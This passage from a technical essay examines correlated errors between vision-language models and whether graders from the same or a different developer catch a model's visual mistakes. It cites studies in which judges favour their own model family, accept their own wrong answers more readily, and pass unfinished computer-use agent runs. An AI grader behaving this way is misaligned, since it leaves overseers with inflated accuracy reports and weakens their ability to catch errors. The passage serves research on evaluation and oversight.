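After this correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. Vision and language models still agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis because it concerns relations between things rather than one ideal description of them. The measure that Huh and colleagues relied on, which counts shared neighbours, is still fairly reliable. Its chance level is only k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n pictures, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000.

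### Why similar features don't imply the same mistakes

Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for why neighbours match when overall structure doesn't. They describe a model's vector for an item X as

$$f(X)=A\,\big(Z(X)\odot M(X)\big)+\eta$$

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes X has, such as "dog", "beach" or "facing left", and is the same for every model. M(X) gives the strength with which a particular model encodes each attribute, A assigns each attribute a direction in the model's vector space, and η is noise. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Two pictures with many attributes in common will be close together in any good model, so neighbours match across models. Distances also depend on M and A, which differ with architecture and training objective.

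The proof assumes that every model encodes each attribute with at least some minimum strength, but that assumption fails for the details that matter here. If a training objective doesn't reward an encoder for preserving the direction a dog faces, M can be close to zero for "facing left" in that encoder but not in another.

Two encoders can have nearly the same neighbours even if only one of them records such a detail. Suppose encoder F represents each dog photograph with three numbers, and a corgi on a beach is (0.7, 0.7, 0.1) if it faces left and (0.7, 0.7, −0.1) if it faces right. Encoder G gives both photographs (0.7, 0.7, 0). The two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.98 in F and 1 in G, so they are close neighbours in both encoders. A simple classifier can read the direction perfectly from F's third number but can only guess with G. The encoders would look almost identical on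 Huh and colleagues' measure, yet F would be an excellent check on G for which way the dog faces.

Encoders that look very different can also make identical mistakes. Suppose G's vectors are F's vectors after some reversible linear transformation T, such as multiplying the number for "beach" by 20. This can change which pictures are neighbours. But for any classifier with weights w,

$$w\cdot g(x)=w\cdot Tf(x)=(T^{\top}w)\cdot f(x)$$

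so every linear classifier on G has an exact counterpart on F that gives the same answers, including the wrong ones. Measures of similarity are useful for finding encoders that may be near-copies, but they can't replace a count of shared errors.

How similar two models are also depends on the images used to compare them. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, calculated CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on 23 datasets, which ranged from everyday photographs to medical scans. Pairs that were most alike on one dataset were usually also most alike on another, with an average correlation of 0.76 between datasets. However, some datasets, such as aircraft and medical images, matched the others poorly.

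Ciernik and colleagues found that the training objective had the greatest influence on how well the ranking of model similarity carried over from one dataset to another. The ranking was most stable among self-supervised models and least stable between image-text models and models trained on labels. Architecture and size mattered less. Image-text models, which include CLIP and SigLIP, were also the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture or training data. These results suggest that combining two CLIP-type encoders from different developers adds little diversity. They also suggest that comparing encoders on everyday photographs may give a misleading picture of how they differ on X-rays.

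Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of training objective and training data are hard to separate in their sample, because only image-text models had trained on the largest collections and none of those models had trained on ImageNet. Their finding also concerns whether similarities are consistent, not how large they are.

They also compared each pair's similarity with the difference in accuracy between the two models. On datasets with one kind of subject, such as flowers, pairs of accurate models were always similar. On varied photographs like those in ImageNet, many pairs were accurate but dissimilar, which suggests there are several good ways to recognise everyday objects. However, equal accuracy doesn't show whether the two models in such a pair fail on different images.

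### What changes when the images stay the same?

The clearest way to separate the effect of the training objective from that of the data is to train different encoders on the same images. Fan and colleagues did this at the largest scale, training DINO-style and CLIP encoders on the same two billion web images, with captions added for CLIP. The released DINOv2 has the same design as their smallest DINO-style encoder but was trained on different images, so the effect of changing the images can be compared with that of changing the objective. Each score in the table is an average over four benchmarks, calculated from their detailed results.

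| Encoder | Parameters | Images | General | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, as released | 1 billion | 142 million selected | 72.0 | 21.4 | 58.9 |
| DINO-style | 1 billion | 2 billion from the web | 71.1 | 23.3 | 55.6 |
| CLIP | 1 billion | 2 billion from the web | 72.3 | 36.5 | 54.2 |
| DINO-style | 7 billion | 2 billion from the web | 74.4 | 31.4 | 61.5 |
| CLIP | 7 billion | 2 billion from the web | 73.0 | 35.3 | 55.4 |

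At one billion parameters, changing the training images moved the scores by at most about three points, while changing the training objective moved the score for text and charts by 13 points. Encoders trained on the same images therefore still differed considerably because of their objectives.

As encoders grew, the gap between those trained with the two objectives shrank from 13 points to four in reading text and charts, but grew from about one point to six on vision-centric questions, which cover details such as position, counting and depth. At seven billion parameters, the DINO-style encoder led on all four vision-centric benchmarks, by five to nine points. Scale doesn't seem to erase every difference between the two objectives, contrary to what a strong reading of the Platonic hypothesis might predict.

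One of those benchmarks is MMVP, which contains the CLIP-blind pairs. With the seven-billion-parameter encoders, the DINO-style VLM got 72 of the 150 pairs right and the CLIP one got 59. The DINO-style model could therefore have been right on anywhere from 13 to 72 of the 91 pairs that the CLIP model failed, which puts its miss rate on those pairs between 21% and 86%.

The choice of test can also distort such comparisons. On MMVP, at one billion parameters, both encoders trained on web images got 56 pairs right, while the released DINOv2 got 71. MMVP's pairs were chosen because the released DINOv2 separates them, so the test may favour that encoder rather than self-supervised encoders in general. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since DINOv2 got only 56 pairs right with larger images.

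Self-supervised encoders can differ from one another. Fan and colleagues also trained masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing the missing parts of a picture, on the same web images. At five billion parameters, the masked autoencoder scored higher than the DINO-style encoder on text and charts (32.7 versus 30.2) but lower on vision-centric questions (56.6 versus 59.8). A builder who wants variety could therefore consider objectives other than CLIP's and DINO's.

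All these results are average scores, and every VLM in the comparison also shared a language model and tuning data. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, measured correlated errors directly, though on a much smaller scale. They trained seven simple classifiers on the same 2,000 images and tested them on 500 others. Two convolutional networks made strongly correlated errors, as did two plain neural networks, but the convolutional networks' errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other models. Training on the same images therefore did not make all the models' errors strongly correlated. But Li and colleagues didn't try to make the classifiers accurate, and models that make many avoidable errors can differ more in their errors than leading encoders can.

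### Which shared mistakes can diversity remove?

Errors that come from a shared objective are the easiest to address, because a builder can pair a CLIP-type encoder with a self-supervised one. The benefit may be modest if both learned from the same images. Among the classifiers that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared, shared errors fell sharply only when both the objective and the images changed. The CLIP and DINO encoders in *Data or Language Supervision*, which learned from the same images, also had similar accuracy (53.0% and 53.5%) on a second set of ImageNet-style photographs. They differed mainly in reading text and recognising fine categories, so a different objective is most likely to help with details of this kind.

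Builders can only partly remove errors that come from shared data. They can avoid pairing encoders that learned from the same collection, or whose developers used the same older encoder to select images. Pairing SigLIP 2 with DINOv3 is better in this respect than pairing two encoders trained on Common Crawl. But every large collection of ordinary photographs reflects the habits of the people who took them. To avoid the effects of those habits, developers would need pictures from a different kind of source, such as cameras on robots or computer-generated scenes that show objects equally often from every side.

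Mixing encoders or model families doesn't help when the picture lacks the necessary information. In Mason and colleagues' rotation test on table-top scenes with several pieces of fruit, DINOv2 and DINOv3 both did worse at camera angles that hid more of the fruit. If an apple completely hides a plum, no encoder can locate the plum from that picture, so the builder needs another photograph.

Researchers could estimate the size of each cause by training four encoders, one CLIP and one DINO-style encoder on each of two captioned image collections that don't overlap. They could then measure how much the error correlation falls when only the training images differ and when only the objective differs. The correlation that remains when both differ would come from the difficulty of the pictures and the habits that all photographers share. Fan and colleagues have already trained both types of encoder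 on one such collection.

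## Does a grader from another developer catch more visual mistakes?

A grader, unlike a voter, only has to decide whether a proposed answer is right. This can be easier than answering the question, because the grader doesn't need the right answer to recognise a wrong one. If a VLM reports three dogs and the grader has already found four, it can reject the answer without counting the rest. But for many visual questions, checking an answer is as hard as producing it. To check that a dog faces left, the grader has to work out which way the dog faces, as the model did. The grader may also be biased towards the proposed answer.

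### Detection and false alarms

A useful grader has a high detection rate, the share of the model's mistakes that it rejects. This equals one minus the conditional miss rate. It also needs a low false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects, because a grader could detect every mistake simply by rejecting every answer.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that a detection rate can mislead by itself. Mohammadi put faults into correct runs of a text-based support agent, then gave a 14-billion-parameter judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge couldn't have noticed them. It still flagged 34–76% of them, because it flagged the same share of the fault-free originals. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

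Testers also need to try the grader on the model's own mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a grader can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones a particular model tends to make. Repeating the check doesn't solve this. Suppose a grader always accepts 20% of a model's mistakes and has a 10% chance of accepting each of the rest. One check lets through 28% of the mistakes. Three checks would let through about 2% if every mistake were equally hard to catch, but here they let through about 20%.

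Better models make mistakes that are harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 text models grade their own and one another's answers. Weak models' errors were easy to reject because those models often contradicted themselves, which capable models rarely did.

### Text judges favour models that make similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues tested nine text judges on answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers and their CAPA measure to calculate how similar each model's mistakes were to each judge's. The judges then marked the free-text answers without an answer key.

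Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, since accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the judge missed more errors. If a model has accuracy a, and the judge has false-alarm rate f and miss rate m on its answers, the share it marks as right is

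$$s=a(1-f)+(1-a)m$$

A judge can therefore favour a model by rejecting fewer of its right answers or by accepting more of its wrong ones. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right, although that model chose the right option only 41% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B chose the right option more often, 51% of the time, but the judge marked only 67% of its answers as right. If both models were about as accurate when answering in their own words as when choosing an option, the judge accepted at least 51% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least 33% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

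Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. If the trend continues, using a grader from another developer will help less as models improve.

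*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) also tested text rather than images, but compared self-checking, checking within a family and checking across families more directly. It measured the gain in accuracy from asking a model for new answers until the grader accepts one. With unlimited attempts, this gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the model's original accuracy. The gain was largest when the grader came from a different family, smaller when it was another model from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself.

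Part of that ranking may come from which models the graders were checking. For a strong grader, models from other families are often weaker than models from its own, so they have more room to improve and make more obvious mistakes. Lu and colleagues also counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, so in some of their cross-family pairs both models come from the same developer.

A grader is likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. This should hold for questions about images, such as which way a dog faces, as well as for text. The size of the effect may differ, though, because text judges all receive the same words, whereas image graders may use encoders that drop different details. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more in mathematics and logic than in recalling facts, where a grader needs the same knowledge as the model. Many visual questions may be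 closer to recall, because checking the answer means reading the same detail from the picture.

### Can image graders spot inserted errors?

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested graders from four developers on over 4,000 altered answers and generated images, with 40 types of alteration. In the image-to-text part, they took good answers to questions about pictures and changed a detail, such as replacing strawberries with raspberries. People checked that each change deserved a lower score and set aside harmless changes, such as paraphrases.

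The table gives results for the image-to-text part with the simplest prompts. When graders scored one answer at a time, Khan and colleagues counted an error as missed if the altered answer got the same score as the original. When graders compared the two answers, an error counted as missed if they didn't prefer the original.

| Grader | Errors missed, scoring one answer | Harmless changes that altered the score | Errors missed, comparing two answers |
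|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3% | 56.6% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 52.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 56.9% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6% | 50.0% | 14.3% |

The first column overstates how often the graders noticed errors, because their scores also often changed after harmless changes, as the second column shows. Claude's score changed after 58.4% of the inserted errors and 56.9% of the harmless changes, so a changed score was almost no evidence that it had noticed an error. Gemini did better, at 67.7% and 56.6%. The first column also includes scores that rose after an error was inserted. Comparing two answers seems much more reliable, but a builder with only one answer can't do that.

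The prompt mattered at least as much as the developer. When Khan and colleagues asked for separate scores on criteria such as visual grounding, Claude's miss rate fell from 41.6% to 24.6%, below Gemini's 27.8%. But Claude also changed its scores after 73.7% of the harmless edits, so it may just have become more sensitive to any change.

When graders scored one answer at a time, they had the most trouble with errors about visible details, such as an object's identity, colour or position, and errors about context, such as calling a kimono a sari. They missed far fewer of both when they compared two answers. In generated images, violations of physics or common sense, such as a shadow pointing towards the light, were the hardest to catch. Style clashes and other faults in the scene as a whole were the easiest. The four graders missed 46–55% of the errors in these images when they scored one image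 at a time with the simplest prompt.

The miss rates don't show whether graders from different developers missed the same errors, but Khan and colleagues have released their data, so researchers could count the shared misses.

Even that count wouldn't settle how well these graders catch errors in real models' answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both the original answers and the altered versions, inserting the errors deliberately. A model that changes "left" to "right" on request may still be able to tell which way the dog faces. If it makes the same error unprompted, it probably can't tell, and a similar grader may have the same problem.

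### Do image graders forgive their own mistakes?

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested graders on real mistakes. Six small open-weight VLMs answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then graded all six models' wrong answers without being told which model had written them, producing 122,364 verdicts.

All six graders accepted their own mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes. Jin and colleagues report the difference as an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it. After they adjusted for how lenient each grader was and how convincing each model's errors were, the ratio ranged from 2.3 to 8.5. At those ratios, a grader that accepts half of other models' mistakes would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

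A grader might favour its own style of answer, right or wrong, so Jin and colleagues also tested 1,200 answers, half right and half wrong. On average, graders accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers, but they also accepted their own right answers 10.5 points more often. Much of the apparent benefit of using a different model would therefore come from its being stricter overall. The difference between the two figures, about seven points, is better evidence that a model has particular trouble recognising its own mistakes. Estimates of this difference varied widely between models, and two were negative.

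Changing models also left most of the problem unsolved. The six models accepted 71% of the wrong answers when they graded their own work. A drop of 17.6 points suggests that another model would still accept roughly half.

Models don't seem to accept wrong answers mainly because they defer to the proposed answer. When Jin and colleagues hid the answer and had the same model solve the question again, it repeated the original error, or gave a compatible one, about 76% of the time. It found the right answer only 8% of the time. When the models graded by comparing the new answer with the old one, they accepted 83–95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, which was more than with ordinary grading. Hiding the answer might work better with a different model, but that is close to asking two models to vote.

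Jin and colleagues got better results by making the check more specific. The model first gives a second answer, then writes a neutral question about the visible detail where the two answers differ. In a fresh session, it looks for that detail in the picture without seeing either answer, and a final step matches the finding to one of them. This cut the share of wrong answers accepted from about 73% to 40% on average. But the results imply that the share of right answers accepted also fell, from 84% to 62%, so the method would send many more right answers for review.

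The study compares each model with all the others, without separating out models from the same developer. Two of the six, Gemma 4 and MedGemma, come from Google. The researchers could use the existing verdicts to check whether each accepts the other's mistakes, but one pair wouldn't establish a general family effect.

Studies of image captions suggest that graders favour models from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that graders tended to favour their own captions, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found the same for multimodal judges' own responses. Among models based on Qwen, graders favoured a related model in nine of 12 pairings. However, *MemLens* (2026) found no sign that a Qwen3-VL grader favoured Qwen models on questions about long multimodal histories. That grader was lenient to all models, wrongly accepting 29 answers and wrongly rejecting only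 two. A grader that prefers a related model's captions doesn't necessarily miss more of that model's visual mistakes.

### Graders of computer-use agents

Computer-use agents operate software by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. Graders decide whether an agent finished its task. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested multimodal graders on about 1,300 runs and found that some caught only half of the failures. The graders' reasoning often justified the agent's mistakes.

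Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *OSReward*. Agents based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models produced 1,019 runs. People labelled each run as a success or failure, and 27 models graded them. Every grader's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task. Failures that involved misreading the screen were harder to catch than faulty plans, which graders could often spot in the agent's written reasoning.

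The graders relied far more on the agent's written thoughts and actions than on the screenshots. Removing the thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the grader received changed only 5–7%, about as many as running the same grader twice. A second developer's vision encoder can't help much if both graders rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

Combining graders from different developers helped little. A vote of the top three was about one point more accurate than the best grader alone. On 99% of runs, at least one grader in the pool was right, so the graders differed, but voting wasn't a reliable way to pick out the right one. The main results combine runs from all four agent families, so they don't show whether Claude graders miss more of the Claude agents' failures.

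*Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) compares graders from the same model family and a different one on search agents. It measures how often each agrees with the study's main grader, which tests whether the verdicts are stable but not whether they are right.

No published study appears to vary both the model's family and the grader's family and report how many visual mistakes each pairing catches. Jin and colleagues' results show that a model is poor at catching its own mistakes, and the text studies suggest that graders from the same family are also worse than those from other families. But we don't know how much using a grader from another developer helps with images when the graders are equally accurate.

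A program can be a more independent check than any VLM. In *OpenComputer* (2026), programs that inspected the software's internal state matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a model that graded screenshots. Many important mistakes were tiny on screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell, but the program could read the cell's contents directly.

### A stronger relative or a weaker outsider?

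A builder may have to choose between an accurate grader from the model's own family and a weaker one from elsewhere. Let p₁ be the model's error rate, p₂ the share of the grader's verdicts that are wrong, and φ the correlation between the two kinds of error. The share of the model's mistakes that the grader misses is then

$$m=p_2+\varphi\sqrt{\frac{p_2(1-p_2)(1-p_1)}{p_1}}$$

Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 pictures wrong.

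| Grader | Wrong verdicts | φ | Mistakes missed, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, same family | 5% | 0.50 | 38 | 12 |
| Weak, other family | 20% | 0.25 | 50 | 150 |
| Strong, other family | 5% | 0.35 | 28 | 22 |

The weak grader from another family misses more mistakes than the strong grader from the model's own family, even though its errors are only half as correlated with the model's. It would catch as many only if that correlation (φ) were below about 0.15, and it would still raise far more false alarms. The best choice in this example is an equally strong grader from another family, if one is available.

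Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a grader's accuracy can matter more than whether it comes from another developer. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 11% of failed runs, while Qwen3-VL-235B missed 45%. Suppose a builder wants to check a Claude agent, and Opus's odds of missing a failure rise by as much as Jin and colleagues found when models graded their own answers. With their lowest odds ratio, Opus's miss rate would rise to 22%, and with their highest, to 52%. Opus would still be a better grader than Qwen with five of the six ratios. These ratios come from small models grading their own medical answers, so this is only a rough guide. But the builder could avoid having Claude grade Claude by using GPT-5.5, which missed 12% of failures and was almost exactly as accurate as Opus overall.

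A weaker grader can still be worth using if it catches more mistakes and its false alarms take little effort to review. For example, the open-weight text judges that Hossain and colleagues tested would catch slightly more of a leading model's errors than another leading judge would, but they would also flag far more correct decisions as wrong. With 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, the builder would have to review about 49 extra false alarms for each extra error caught. That may be reasonable for medical scans but not for photo captions.

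### Choosing a grader from measured errors

To choose a grader, a builder can start with pictures from the intended use, including plenty of hard ones, and have several people agree on the answers to questions about them. Picking pictures because one candidate grader failed on them would put that grader at an unfair disadvantage. The model being tested then answers the questions, and every candidate grades the same answers, both right and wrong.

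A builder choosing a single grader doesn't need to calculate a correlation, because each grader's miss rate on the model's own mistakes already includes the effect of shared blind spots. If the graders give scores instead of verdicts, the builder can set each one's cut-off so that they all reject the same share of right answers, say 5%, before comparing miss rates. Otherwise, a grader could have a lower miss rate just because it is stricter.

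Testing the graders on the same mistakes makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that on 200 mistakes, one grader misses 60 and another misses 80. If they miss 45 in common, the first grader alone misses 15 and the second alone misses 35. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If they miss only ten in common, the split is 50 to 70, and chance would produce one that uneven about 8% of the time.

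Independence also matters when the builder uses two graders and reviews any answer that either one rejects. Suppose that, out of 100 mistakes, grader A misses 30, B misses 35 and C misses 45.

| Pair | Mistakes both miss | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25 | 75 |
| A and C | 12 | 88 |

C is the worst grader alone but the better one to pair with A. The builder also has to count the correct answers that either grader rejects, because a second grader can add false alarms but can't remove any.

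A test made up of hard pictures will usually overstate how many mistakes a grader misses in practice. The builder can correct for this by measuring the model's error rate and the grader's miss rate separately for easy and hard pictures, then weighting the results by how common each kind is there. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every pairing of model and grader against known answers, so the builder should repeat the test after updating either one. An improved model may no longer make the mistakes its grader was good at catching.
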